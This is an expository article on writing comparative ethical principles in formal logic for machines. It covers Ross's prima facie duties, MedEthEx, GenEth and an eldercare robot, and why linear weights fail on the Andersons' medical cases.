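# Writing comparative ethical principles in formal logic for machines

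## Conflicting duties and what a formal principle must do

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy that studies how machines ought to behave toward people and other machines. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 systems and drew on the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An aircraft autopilot is an implicit ethical agent. Its engineers designed it to land passengers safely, but its software contains no ethical premises. An explicit ethical agent has ethical premises that a reader can find in its program or its reasoning. A comparative ethical principle is one such premise, a rule written in logic for when one action is ethically preferable to another. Some researchers write these rules by hand, and others have programs learn them from cases that ethicists have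 judged.

A medical dilemma shows why the rules are hard to write. When a competent adult patient refuses a recommended treatment, the health worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, an advisory program built around this choice. In one of its cases, a patient refuses, on long-standing religious grounds, an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, and the health worker should accept the refusal. In another, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months because he has convinced himself, against the evidence, that he doesn't have cancer. Here the health worker should try again.

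The rule "prevent the most harm" gets the first case wrong, and "do as the patient wishes" gets the second wrong. The cases differ in how far the decision is the patient's own. Anderson and colleagues count a decision as fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and the consequences of refusing, and is free enough of both outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and inner constraints, such as pain, medication or irrational fear.

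### Duties that can give way

The usual vocabulary for such conflicts comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose and could, by breaking the promise, prevent a serious accident or help its victims. He thinks breaking the promise is plainly justified. He rejects two simpler accounts. Kant held that a promise may never be broken to relieve distress. G. E. Moore held that the only duty is to produce the most good, which gives a promise no weight of its own. On Ross's account, the agent has both a duty to keep the promise and a duty to the victims, and in these circumstances the duty to the victims is stronger.

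Ross called such claims prima facie duties, meaning duties that hold unless a stronger duty overrides them in the case at hand. He apologised for the phrase, because "prima facie" suggests a first appearance that may turn out to be an illusion, and he meant an objective feature of the situation. The promise still counts in favour of meeting the friend, even when the accident counts for more. Ross used the term "duty proper" for what the agent ought to do once every prima facie duty is taken into account.

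His list has seven entries:

- fidelity, which covers keeping promises and not lying
- reparation for wrongs one has done
- gratitude for services received
- justice, or the distribution of happiness according to merit
- beneficence
- self-improvement
- non-maleficence, the duty not to injure others

Ross did not claim that the list was complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* recounts that he went on to argue that justice and self-improvement fall under the duty to produce as much good as possible, which leaves five duties. He also held that non-maleficence binds more strongly than beneficence, since we do not think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive.

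When these duties conflict, Ross holds that the right act is the one, among all those open to the agent, with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. This defines the right act but gives no way to find it. He wrote that "no general rules can, so far as I can see, be laid down" for comparing the strength of the duties. He allowed that the duties to keep promises, make reparation and return services carry a great deal of weight. Beyond that, he quoted Aristotle's statement that "the decision rests with perception" and admitted that this perception is highly fallible.

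Medical ethics has a shorter list. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, and Beauchamp briefly defines each in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*. Respect for autonomy means respecting the decision-making capacities of autonomous persons. Nonmaleficence means not causing harm. Beneficence means providing benefits and balancing them against risks and costs, and justice means distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly. All four are prima facie duties. In the refusal dilemma, respect for autonomy can conflict with nonmaleficence and beneficence.

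Beauchamp and Childress offer two tools for handling conflicts. Specification narrows a norm until the conflict shrinks or disappears. For example, a physician who also does research owes care to present patients and knowledge to future ones. A specified rule might let her take on both roles with the same patients only if she tells them she is doing both. Balancing weighs the norms in a single case. *Compassionate Principlism* (Braus 2024) repeats their example, which closely resembles Ross's, of a physician who must choose between staying late with a patient and taking her son to the library as promised. The physician considers how urgent the library trip is and whether a colleague could step in. Neither tool is an algorithm. Beauchamp sees "no escape from the exercise of judgment" and rejects any system of fixed priorities among rules.

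### The missing procedure

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a defect. Braus cites critics such as K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, who objected that no moral theory ties the four principles together, so they give no unified guide to action. Raanan Gillon counts the lack of a ranking as "a major advantage", because putting autonomy first, for instance, would impose an Anglo-American preference on cultures that give more weight to family and community. John Rawls thought a plurality of principles with no criteria for weighing them was "half a conception". Ross had already answered that his rivals were no better off, because anyone choosing between producing knowledge and producing pleasure must also rely on an opinion about which is the greater good.

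Unlike a doctor, who can work with principles and judgment, a program needs a procedure. Anderson and colleagues set four requirements for a theory that could supply one. It must be consistent, never making an act both right and wrong in the same circumstances. It must be complete, settling how to act in any dilemma. It must also be practical enough for people to follow, and it must agree with the intuition of expert ethicists. In their view, hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one likely to bring the greatest net pleasure, meets the first three requirements but fails the fourth, because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

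They argue that Ross's theory can fail all four requirements. One duty may favour an act that another opposes, which they count as inconsistency. Because the theory then gives no single answer, it is also incomplete and impractical. Anyone can also rationalise a convenient choice by claiming that the duty supporting it matters most, even if experts disagree.

The charge of inconsistency is the weakest of these. An act can be prima facie right in one respect and prima facie wrong in another without contradiction, and Ross introduced the distinction between prima facie duty and duty proper to allow for this. The other charges are harder to answer. Ross believed that there is a right act in each case, but two people who weigh the duties differently have nothing further to appeal to. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, an article on the Andersons' project, calls this the "decision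 principle problem". The Andersons propose keeping the several duties and adding a rule for cases where they conflict.

### A principle as a formula

In logic, a predicate is an expression with blanks that becomes true or false once someone fills them in. "Is tall" has one blank and "is taller than" has two. A principle is a two-place predicate, p(a1, a2), meant to be true when action a1 is ethically preferable to action a2. Anderson and colleagues write it as supersedes(Action1, Action2). In the antibiotic case, p(accept, try again) should be true and p(try again, accept) false. This format requires only a judgment of which of two actions is better, not a measure of how good each one is overall.

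Three logical words are enough to write one. "And" (∧) makes a statement that is true when both its parts are true. "Or" (∨) makes one that is true when at least one part is. "If" (←) joins a conclusion on the left to its conditions on the right. A rule with a single conclusion, and conditions joined only by "and", is a Horn clause. Two Horn clauses are enough for a toy principle about promises:

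```
p(a1, a2) ← more_good(a1, a2)
p(a1, a2) ← keeps_promise(a1) ∧ breaks_promise(a2) ∧ equal_good(a1, a2)
```

The first clause covers Ross's accident, where helping the victims does more good than keeping the appointment. The second covers another of his judgments: if keeping a promise and helping a stranger would do equal amounts of good, one should keep the promise. The principle is true if either clause is met, and false if neither is. The same content also fits on one line, with the two sets of conditions joined by "or":

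```
p(a1, a2) ← more_good(a1, a2) ∨ (keeps_promise(a1) ∧ breaks_promise(a2) ∧ equal_good(a1, a2))
```

Logicians call this shape, an "or" of "ands", disjunctive normal form. Each bracket is one sufficient ground for preferring a1.

### Moving between cases and principles

Ross also described a case in which the toy principle fails. Keeping a promise would bring 1,000 units of good to the person it was made to, breaking it would bring 1,001 units to someone else, and all other effects are equal. Ross thinks the promise still binds, but breaking it is preferable under the principle's first clause.

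Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium describes how to decide what to revise when moral commitments conflict. It begins with considered judgments, the ones people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that fit and explain those judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, either may change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version, which fits principles to people's initial judgments with only minor corrections, from the wide version that Rawls endorsed. The wide version also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from other fields, and any judgment can be revised.

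A utilitarian might keep the first clause and give up the judgment about the promise. Someone who shares Ross's judgment will mend the principle instead:

```
p(a1, a2) ← much_more_good(a1, a2)
p(a1, a2) ← keeps_promise(a1) ∧ breaks_promise(a2) ∧ similar_good(a1, a2)
```

This version agrees with Ross on all three cases.

Anderson and colleagues took their procedure from Rawls. They collect dilemmas on which ethicists agree and derive a principle from them using inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules fitting given positive and negative examples. They then test the principle on further cases and refine it where it departs from the ethicists' intuitions. They mostly revise the principle to fit the judgments, rather than the reverse, which is closer to the narrow version than to the wide one. If the experts share a mistake, the principle will contain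 it. Where the experts disagree, the system has nothing to learn from, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge.

### Three meanings of "consistent" and "complete"

The literature on formal principles uses these two words in three ways, and a claim that holds in one sense can fail in another.

| Applied to | Consistent | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| An ethical theory | It never makes one act both right and wrong | It yields an answer in every dilemma |
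| A learned principle | It is true of no negative case | It is true of every positive case |
| A proof system | It never proves both a formula and its negation | It proves every formula that is valid in its semantics |

A positive case is a judged pair of actions with the preferred one first, and a negative case is the same pair reversed. With respect to its cases, the revised principle is complete, because it is true of all three positive cases from Ross, and consistent, because it is true of none of the negative ones. Anderson and Anderson use "complete" and "consistent" in this sense in *GENETH*, a later program that learns principles in several domains.

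As an ethical theory, the same principle is neither complete nor consistent. Suppose nobody has promised anything, and one action would do 1,001 units of good and the other 1,000. Neither clause applies in either direction, so the principle doesn't rank the two actions, although Ross is clear that in the absence of special obligations we ought to do the most good. Now suppose an agent has made two promises and can keep only one, with similar good either way. Each action keeps one promise and breaks the other, so by the second clause each is preferable to the other. If an action is right when it is preferable to the alternative and wrong when the alternative is preferable to it, both actions are right and wrong at once.

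The third sense of completeness comes from logic. A proof system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving formulas, and a semantics fixes what the formulas mean. A formula is valid if it is true under every interpretation that the semantics allows, as "A or not A" is in classical logic. A proof system is complete if it can derive every valid formula. This matters for deontic logic, which has operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. But completeness doesn't show that the moral premises are good, because a complete proof system derives the consequences of bad premises as reliably as those of good ones.

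### Why write the rule down

A careful reader can find both faults in the two clauses without testing the principle on a thousand dilemmas, and this is much of the case for explicit rules. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, contrast readable logic rules with statistical models whose inner workings even experts cannot follow. Software can do some of the checking too. Anderson and colleagues chose Horn clauses partly because a program can then confirm automatically that a principle is consistent across all cases. Explicit rules can also serve as reasons. In GenEth, a reader can trace each clause back to the cases that produced it, and Anderson and Anderson propose citing those cases to justify what a system does. However, only the rule itself is open to inspection in this way. The word "much" in the corrected principle stands for a measurement that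 somebody has to decide how to make.

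## Describing actions by how far they satisfy or violate duties

The systems that Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson built with their collaborators use a small whole number to represent how far an action satisfies or violates a duty. An ethicist or a program scores every action on every duty, and the principle uses only these scores. Anyone judging such a principle therefore needs to know what the numbers mean and who or what assigned them.

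### From features to differences

Anderson and Anderson use driving examples to explain the encoding in GenEth. In one, a driver is speeding and the car's GPS destination is a hospital. An automated system can take control of the car or leave the driver in charge.

The ethicist first names the ethically relevant features of an action, those that count for or against it, such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy. An integer gives the degree of each feature, positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent.

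Each feature has a corresponding duty to maximise or minimise it. If the duty is to maximise the feature, the duty value equals the feature's degree. If the duty is to minimise it, the duty value is the negative of that degree, so an action with harm of degree 1 scores −1 on the duty to minimise harm. A positive duty value therefore means the action satisfies the duty, a negative value means it violates the duty, and 0 means it does neither.

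An action is a list of duty values, and the principle uses no other information about it. The driving example has five duties: to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people.

| | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the driver in charge | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Take control | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
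| Difference (Δ) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

The last row encodes the pair of actions. The ethicist judged it better to leave the driver in charge, so subtracting the second row from the first gives the positive case, (0, 0, 2, −2, 2). Reversing the subtraction gives the negative case, (0, 0, −2, 2, −2). Each clause of a principle sets thresholds for these differences. The condition Δharm ≥ 1, for example, is true of the positive case and false of the negative one.

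GenEth starts without any features or duties. The ethicist supplies the features case by case. If a feature is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, the program infers a duty to maximise it. If the feature is absent from the better action or present in the worse one, the program infers a duty to minimise it. Without supervision, this rule can produce the wrong duty. For example, when a driver keeps drifting out of the lane, the ethicist thinks the system should take control. Respect for autonomy is then absent from the better action, so the rule would produce a duty to minimise it.

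### What the values mean in MedEthEx

In MedEthEx, the program for patients who refuse treatment, Anderson and colleagues gave each value a specific meaning.

| Value | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | The action will likely prevent severe harm | The action will likely improve the patient's quality of life significantly | The worker follows the patient's wishes and believes the decision is fully autonomous |
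| +1 | The action will likely prevent some harm | The action will likely improve it somewhat | The worker follows the patient's wishes but believes the decision is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | The action will likely neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve it | (no meaning) |
| −1 | The action will likely cause some preventable harm | The other action would likely have improved it somewhat | The worker tries again to change the patient's mind |
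| −2 | The action will likely cause severe preventable harm | The other action would likely have improved it significantly | (no meaning) |

Autonomy has only three possible values. The dilemma always involves the patient's autonomy, which rules out 0, and the health worker never forces treatment on anyone, which rules out −2.

An action gets a negative value for beneficence when the other action would have benefited the patient. A forgone benefit is thus a violation, and every benefit counts twice in the difference between the two actions. If trying again would improve the patient's life somewhat, it scores +1 and accepting the refusal scores −1, a difference of 2. Harm works the same way in the judged cases. For the life-saving antibiotic, trying again scores +2 on non-maleficence and accepting the refusal scores −2.

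This pairing limits the dilemma to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases, the number that Anderson and colleagues report. The harm at stake can be absent, moderate or severe, the benefit also has three levels, and the decision is either fully autonomous or not. Differences between −4 and 4 on three duties would allow 9³ = 729 combinations, so a principle defined over these differences also determines the verdict for hundreds of combinations that cannot occur in this dilemma.

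### Who supplies the numbers

During training, an ethicist rates each duty for each action on a five-point scale from "very violated" to "very satisfied" and says which action is right. A health worker using the finished program answers questions about the dilemma instead of entering integers. MedEthEx has a question tree for each duty, which Anderson and colleagues implement as a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states in which each answer leads to the next state. The early states are questions, and the final states are duty values or requests for more information. The questions for autonomy, for instance, could cover the patient's understanding, then outside pressure, then inner constraints.

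A robot that acts on its own has to score its possible actions without asking a person. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how an eldercare robot does this. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, built the robot both in simulation and as a physical machine. The robot reduces its sensor data and initial instructions to ten yes/no perceptions, such as "low battery", "medication reminder time" and "refused medication". It then runs these through a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in the duty scores for every action. A program derived the tree from example situations and scores supplied by the project's ethicist.

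The robot has six possible actions and seven duties, so each situation produces a grid of 42 numbers. Liao and colleagues work through a situation in which it is time for medication, the robot has reminded the patient, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. Two of the duties, to minimise non-interaction and to prevent persistent immobility, score 0 throughout. The other five score as follows:

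| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Minimise harm | Maximise good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn that it will notify an overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Given these scores, the robot's principle selects the warning. An action's scores depend on the situation. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) shows another grid for the same robot, in which reminding scores +1 on honouring commitments and is the preferable action. Here, after the refusal, it scores −1.

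Some entries look odd, such as the +1 charging gets for maintaining readiness even though the battery is already full. A reader can spot this because the grid is explicit, but the principle cannot correct it.

Perceptions can also be wrong. The original robot treats them all as facts, so it could accept both "low battery" and "fully charged". Liao and colleagues add rules for such conflicts. A low battery implies that the battery is not full, but if the battery is not working normally, a full reading does not imply that it is not low. Given both perceptions and the fact that the battery is faulty, the robot concludes that the charge is low.

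### Ranks treated as distances

"Somewhat violated" and "very violated" are ordinal labels, which give an order but not the distances between ranks. Subtracting one from another assumes those distances are known. In the robot's grid, warning the patient scores 1 lower on autonomy than leaving him alone to seek a task, and notifying the overseer scores 1 lower than warning him. The encoding treats these two differences as equal, though nobody has measured either.

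Changing the numbers assigned to the labels can change verdicts, even if the labels stay in the same order. Suppose the ethicist writes "very satisfied" as 5 instead of 2, and "very violated" as −5 instead of −2. An action scoring +1 still beats one scoring −1 by 2, but a "very satisfied" action now beats a neutral one by 5 instead of 2. A clause that requires a difference of at least 3 was false of both pairs before the change and is now true of the second.

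MedEthEx largely avoids the problem because its scores are paired. Each possible difference corresponds to one level of harm, benefit or autonomy at stake, so stretching the scale keeps the differences in order and the thresholds can be adjusted to match. When a robot chooses among six actions, stretching the scale can change that order. A threshold principle still assumes less than a sum would, because it compares harm with harm and autonomy with autonomy, without assuming that a point of one is worth a point of the other.

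### Probability, time and numbers of people

JEREMY, the Andersons' first program, keeps some of these quantities separate. Anderson and colleagues wrote it to implement hedonistic act utilitarianism. For each person an action would affect, it takes as input the pleasure or displeasure they would get, from 2 to −2, and its likelihood, which it converts to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers and adds up the results for everyone affected. A mild pleasure that is very likely therefore contributes more (1 × 0.8 = 0.8) than a great one that is not very likely (2 × 0.2 = 0.4).

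A duty value does not separately record a duty's intensity, its duration, the number of people affected or the likelihood of the effect. Anderson and colleagues say they consider the first three but have "initially combined" them into one level. MedEthEx includes likelihood in its definitions, where −2 means that the action will *likely* cause severe harm, so a one-in-ten chance of severe harm has no obvious place on the scale.

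Anderson and Anderson reply that time and probability are not ethically relevant features but "meta-features", which affect the values of features. On this view, they belong in the part of the system that calculates the current scores, and the principle can stay simple. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes a small Nao robot that handles time this way. An overseer enters when a patient should take a medication, the greatest harm that missing it could cause (none, some or considerable) and how many hours that harm would take to occur. The overseer also enters the medication's greatest benefit and the hours until the patient would lose it. The robot uses this information to raise or lower its duty values as time passes, so the same principle can lead it to accept a patient's request to wait and later to notify someone.

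The reply works well for time, because a delay changes how much harm is at stake, but it hides an ethical choice when applied to probability. Suppose one action is certain to cause some harm, and another has an even chance of causing severe harm or none. A scoring component that multiplies harm by probability gives both −1 on non-maleficence, and if the other scores match, no principle can distinguish them. Someone who thinks gambling with severe harm is worse has to build that view into the scoring, where a reader of the principle won't see it.

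Anderson and Anderson also allow for attaching probabilities to the clauses of the principle to show how certain the training judgments were, perhaps based on the size of the majority among the ethicists. These probabilities would measure confidence in the rule and wouldn't help with uncertain outcomes.

### Ten thousand beneficiaries

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, accept that the scores work when the patient is the only person who stands to benefit, but object to them when many people do. They imagine a company that testifies falsely against a manager unjustly accused of fraud. She goes to prison, the media are satisfied, and the share price rises. If 10,000 people each gain one unit of benefit, they argue, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh the benefits. If only one shareholder gained, −2 would be enough. They see no reason why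 the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would profit from violating it.

The arithmetic is right for a system that adds the scores. With the violation fixed at −2, the sum for testifying would be 9,998. But a principle made of thresholds doesn't have to add anything. Take a single clause:

```
p(a1, a2) ← Δautonomy ≥ 3
```

In their medical example, Hooker and Kim score respect for autonomy at +2 and its violation at −2. Refusing to testify therefore scores 4 higher on autonomy than testifying, which makes the clause true. It stays true for any number of shareholders because it doesn't include benefit. The principle that MedEthEx learned has a clause of this kind. Each of its other clauses requires an autonomy difference of at least −2, and the difference for testifying is −4, so none of them could reverse the verdict. The objection therefore applies to adding up duty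 values so that one can offset another, but not to listing them.

Part of it survives for lesser violations. Consider a clause that lets a large benefit justify a limited loss of autonomy:

```
p(a1, a2) ← Δbenefit ≥ 3 ∧ Δautonomy ≥ −2
```

If each beneficiary adds one point, three beneficiaries are enough to justify the violation, but two are not. Many people would accept that a large enough benefit can justify a small infringement. However, a principle that uses only the total score must treat one person who gains a great deal the same as three who each gain a little. MedEthEx avoids this because it counts only benefits to the patient. A system that serves many people would need separate duties or a fixed rule about when benefits to different people may be added.

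### When two cases count as identical

Anderson and Anderson call two cases ethically identical if they have the same features to the same degrees. An action can't be right in one such case and wrong in the other, and GenEth checks for these contradictions. If the ethicist stands by both judgments, the cases must differ in a way the encoding has missed. The ethicist then adds a feature or widens the range of an existing one.

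The first driving examples use values from −1 to 1. In a later example, a bale of hay is ahead, another vehicle is close behind, and the driver starts to brake. The ethicist scores taking control at −1 on preventing a collision and 2 on preventing harm to people, and scores leaving the driver in charge at −2 on both. The ranges for both duties therefore expand to −2 to 2, and the ranges for their differences to −4 to 4.

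This requires ethicists to say what distinguishes two cases, which intuition alone doesn't. But an ethicist who has judged one case wrongly can nearly always avoid correcting the mistake by finding another feature that makes the two judgments compatible.

Describing actions this way cannot capture distinctions that nobody has listed. Accepting the patient's refusal of the antibiotic scores −2 on non-maleficence, defined as likely to cause severe harm, even though the infection is what kills the patient. The scale treats causing a death the same as failing to prevent one, while rules about causes and intentions try to distinguish them. In the published discussion *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson says that the set of relevant features is probably not infinite but may need to be divided more finely. Susan Leigh Anderson expects machines to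 work in particular domains where few features matter.

People can also agree on the features and still dispute a score. In another of the Andersons' examples, a patient refuses medication that would make him a little more comfortable, and the system must decide whether to notify an overseer. Hooker and Kim represent the options, in the order harm, benefit and autonomy, as (0, 1, −2) for notifying and (0, −1, 2) for not notifying, but they reject the −2. In their view, an action violates someone's autonomy only if it interferes with what they plan to do. The patient may prefer that the overseer doesn't know, but that preference is not a plan of action. Notifying could violate his autonomy if it made him lose privileges he meant to use, unless he had given informed consent to that arrangement.

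They trace the Andersons' score to a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and find that the book supports it only with the two writers' expert opinion. The dispute is about what autonomy is, and encoding a case means taking a side before the principle is applied. Arvan's *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* uses GenEth to illustrate a broader worry that machines given ethical requirements will interpret them too strictly, too flexibly or too unpredictably.

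### Scores from language models

A one-point difference in a score can change the decision. If the health worker judges the religious patient's refusal of the antibiotic to be slightly less than fully autonomous, accepting it scores +1 on autonomy instead of +2, and MedEthEx's principle switches from accepting the refusal to trying again to change the patient's mind. Any replacement for the human scorer would have to distinguish reliably between scores one point apart.

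*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) describes clinical choices with a coarser version of the Andersons' lists. Each choice promotes, violates or is neutral toward autonomy, beneficence and the other principles of medical ethics. Two choices in a dilemma cannot both promote or both violate the same principle, so they differ on every principle at stake. Such tags show which choice does better on a principle, but give little information about how much better.

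In *Morality is Contextual* (2025), a model has a role more like that of the eldercare robot's perceptions. It turns each scenario into a list of yes/no features, such as whether the victim consented, that are meant to describe the situation without judging it. One benchmark used GPT-4 to extract and assess features for 50 scenarios about stealing. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) has models name up to five morally relevant features of a story and divide 100 points among them by importance. These points are weights and don't measure how far any particular action satisfies a duty. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), models argue that an action satisfies or contradicts a specific rule, and people grade the reasoning.

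Other projects score what models write. *MedConstBench* (2026) uses a panel of judge models to rate answers from 0 to 2 on criteria drawn from the four principles of medical ethics. It uses a panel because single models tend to score their own answers more favourably. This bias would also matter if a model scored actions it had proposed.

*PrinciplismQA* (2025) grades models' answers to questions about medical ethics and finds that most do best on autonomy and justice and struggle with beneficence. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.745 on beneficence and 0.773 on autonomy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without its reasoning mode, scored 0.596 on beneficence and 0.694 on autonomy. Both models are now well behind the best, and a weak answer about beneficence does not necessarily mean that a model would assign the duty a wrong value. Still, the results suggest checking a model's scores duty by duty, because a good average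 could hide a persistent error on one duty.

No one seems to have published how often a language model assigns the same duty values as an ethicist, or how often its values stay the same when a case is reworded.

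## Weighted sums and thresholds over duty differences

The simplest way to get a verdict from duty differences is to multiply each one by a weight and add up the results:

```
p(a1, a2) ← w1·Δd1 + w2·Δd2 + … + wn·Δdn > 0
```

Each w is the weight of one duty. Action a1 is preferable if the sum is positive, a2 is preferable if it is negative, and the two tie if it is zero. The weights set fixed exchange rates between duties. If preventing harm has a weight of 2 and providing benefit a weight of 1, one point of harm prevented offsets two points of benefit lost, regardless of the values for the other duties.

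JEREMY, the Andersons' utilitarian program, is the version with a single duty. Suppose one action is somewhat likely to please Ana a great deal (2 × 0.5 = 1) and very likely to displease Ben a little (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8), so its total is 0.2. Another is very likely to please Ben a little (1 × 0.8 = 0.8) and leaves Ana unaffected, so its total is 0.8. JEREMY recommends the second action. If several actions tie for the highest total, it lists them all, because utilitarianism counts them as equally right. Anderson and colleagues thought an ideal version might follow the theory better than a person could, since it would do the arithmetic exactly, treat everyone impartially and consider every possible action.

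Any positive weight gives the same verdicts when there is only one duty, but with several duties, the choice of weights determines how to resolve the conflicts that Ross left to perception. Anderson and colleagues decided against using weights in MedEthEx because they thought linear weights could not capture how duties relate. Their four training cases are enough to prove this for the numbers they chose.

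### Four judgments that no weights fit

In one case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds. In another, a patient refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. In a third, a patient has a virus that must run its course. Medication could only relieve some of the symptoms, and he refuses it because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. His decision is not fully autonomous, but so little is at stake that the doctor should accept it.

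The remaining patient has a very large noncancerous growth on his face. Other people have repeatedly rejected him because of it, and his career and social life have suffered. Simple, safe surgery would remove the growth, but he refuses it because he is resigned to being an outcast. His doctor is convinced that depression is causing him to refuse. The doctor should try again to persuade him, because the surgery could vastly improve his life and his decision is not fully autonomous.

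The table gives the duty differences for each case, with the better action first. "Harm" stands for the duty of non-maleficence, so a positive number means the better action prevents more harm.

| Case | Better action | Δharm | Δbenefit | Δautonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Virus | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Facial growth | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

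Let h, b and a be the weights of harm, benefit and autonomy. A weighted sum that agrees with the ethicist has to be positive in every row:

```
Antibiotic:      −4h − 4b + 3a > 0
Virus:                −2b + 2a > 0
Chemotherapy:     2h + 2b − 2a > 0
Facial growth:         4b − 2a > 0
```

Doubling the virus inequality and adding the one for the facial growth cancels the benefit terms and leaves 2a > 0, so autonomy must have a positive weight. Doubling the chemotherapy inequality and adding the one for the antibiotic cancels both harm and benefit and leaves −a > 0, so autonomy must have a negative weight. These requirements contradict each other, so no weights fit all four cases.

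Replacing the zero with another cut-off, c, doesn't help. If we count the antibiotic and virus cases twice each, the chemotherapy case four times and the facial growth case once, the nine rows add up to zero on every duty, so their weighted sums also add up to zero. If each sum is greater than c, then c must be negative. But the reversed cases must come out false, so their sums can be no greater than c. Reversing a case negates its sum, so each original sum must be at least −c, which is positive, and the nine sums cannot add up to zero.

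The chemotherapy and antibiotic cases show the conflict most clearly. In the chemotherapy case, an autonomy difference of 2 loses to harm and benefit differences of 2 each. With a positive weight on autonomy, a difference of 4 would then lose to harm and benefit differences of 4 each, and a difference of 3 would lose by more. Yet in the antibiotic case, the ethicist judges that an autonomy difference of 3 wins against harm and benefit differences of 4 each.

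### What the proof leaves open

The proof depends on how far apart the scores are. On MedEthEx's scale, accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores only one point more than accepting a less than fully autonomous one, though nobody measured that difference.

If the steps may be unequal, a sum works. For example, we can replace the size of each difference as follows:

| | Smaller difference | Larger difference |
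|---|---|---|
| Harm | 2 counts as 3 | 4 counts as 4 |
| Benefit | 2 counts as 1 | 4 counts as 3 |
| Autonomy | 2 counts as 2 | 3 counts as 10 |

The worker accepts the refusal if the count for autonomy is greater than the counts for harm and benefit together. A fully autonomous refusal counts as 10, and harm and benefit add up to at most 7, so the worker always accepts it. Any other refusal counts as 2, so the worker accepts it only if nothing is at stake (0) or the only thing at stake is a moderate benefit (1). In every other case the opposing count is at least 3, and the worker tries again. This rule gives the right answer in all 18 possible cases.

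Changing a single score is also enough. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +8 on autonomy instead of +2, linear weights of 4 for harm, 2 for benefit and 3 for autonomy fit all 18 cases. In the antibiotic case, the autonomy difference becomes 9 and contributes 27, against 16 for harm and 8 for benefit.

The proof therefore counts against linear weights on these particular integers, but not against weighing in general, so Ross's idea of a balance of prima facie rightness over wrongness is unaffected. The repair has a weakness, however, because the 8 was chosen to reproduce the verdicts, and any larger number would also reproduce them with the same weights.

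Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, offer a more principled way to get unequal steps. In their model, facts that count for or against an option have weights, which other facts can change. An amplifier raises the weight of a reason, an attenuator lowers it, and an undercutter reduces it to zero. In their example, someone has promised his mother to eat a piece of cake, but his hungry niece is looking on. Earlier that day, the niece stole a toy from another child.

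The promise and his pleasure each count 2 for eating the cake. The niece's hunger counts 3 for giving it to her and her pleasure counts 2, but the theft counts 3 against rewarding her. Eating the cake wins 4 to 2. Then his mother sees the niece's face and releases him from the promise, which undercuts that reason. The niece also sincerely regrets the theft, which lowers its weight from 3 to 1. Giving her the cake now wins 4 to 2.

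MedEthEx's dilemma fits this model too. The patient's refusal is a reason to accept, with weight 6, and full autonomy is an amplifier that adds 21. Moderate harm counts 8 for trying again and severe harm counts 16, while a moderate benefit counts 4 and a large one counts 8. The totals are the same as with the weights 4, 2 and 3, but the amplifier now explains the jump from 6 to 27. Alcaraz and colleagues call GenEth's representation "flat" because all its considerations are of one type and none modify others. They add up the final weights of the reasons, but acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether reasons can be summed this way.

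### Clauses made of thresholds

The Andersons chose a form that avoids exchange rates altogether. A clause sets a minimum for each duty difference, and the principle is true if at least one clause has all its minimums met. Anderson and Anderson give the general formula, for n duties and m clauses:

```
p(a1, a2) ← (Δd1 ≥ v1,1 ∧ … ∧ Δdn ≥ vn,1)
          ∨ …
          ∨ (Δd1 ≥ v1,m ∧ … ∧ Δdn ≥ vn,m)
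```

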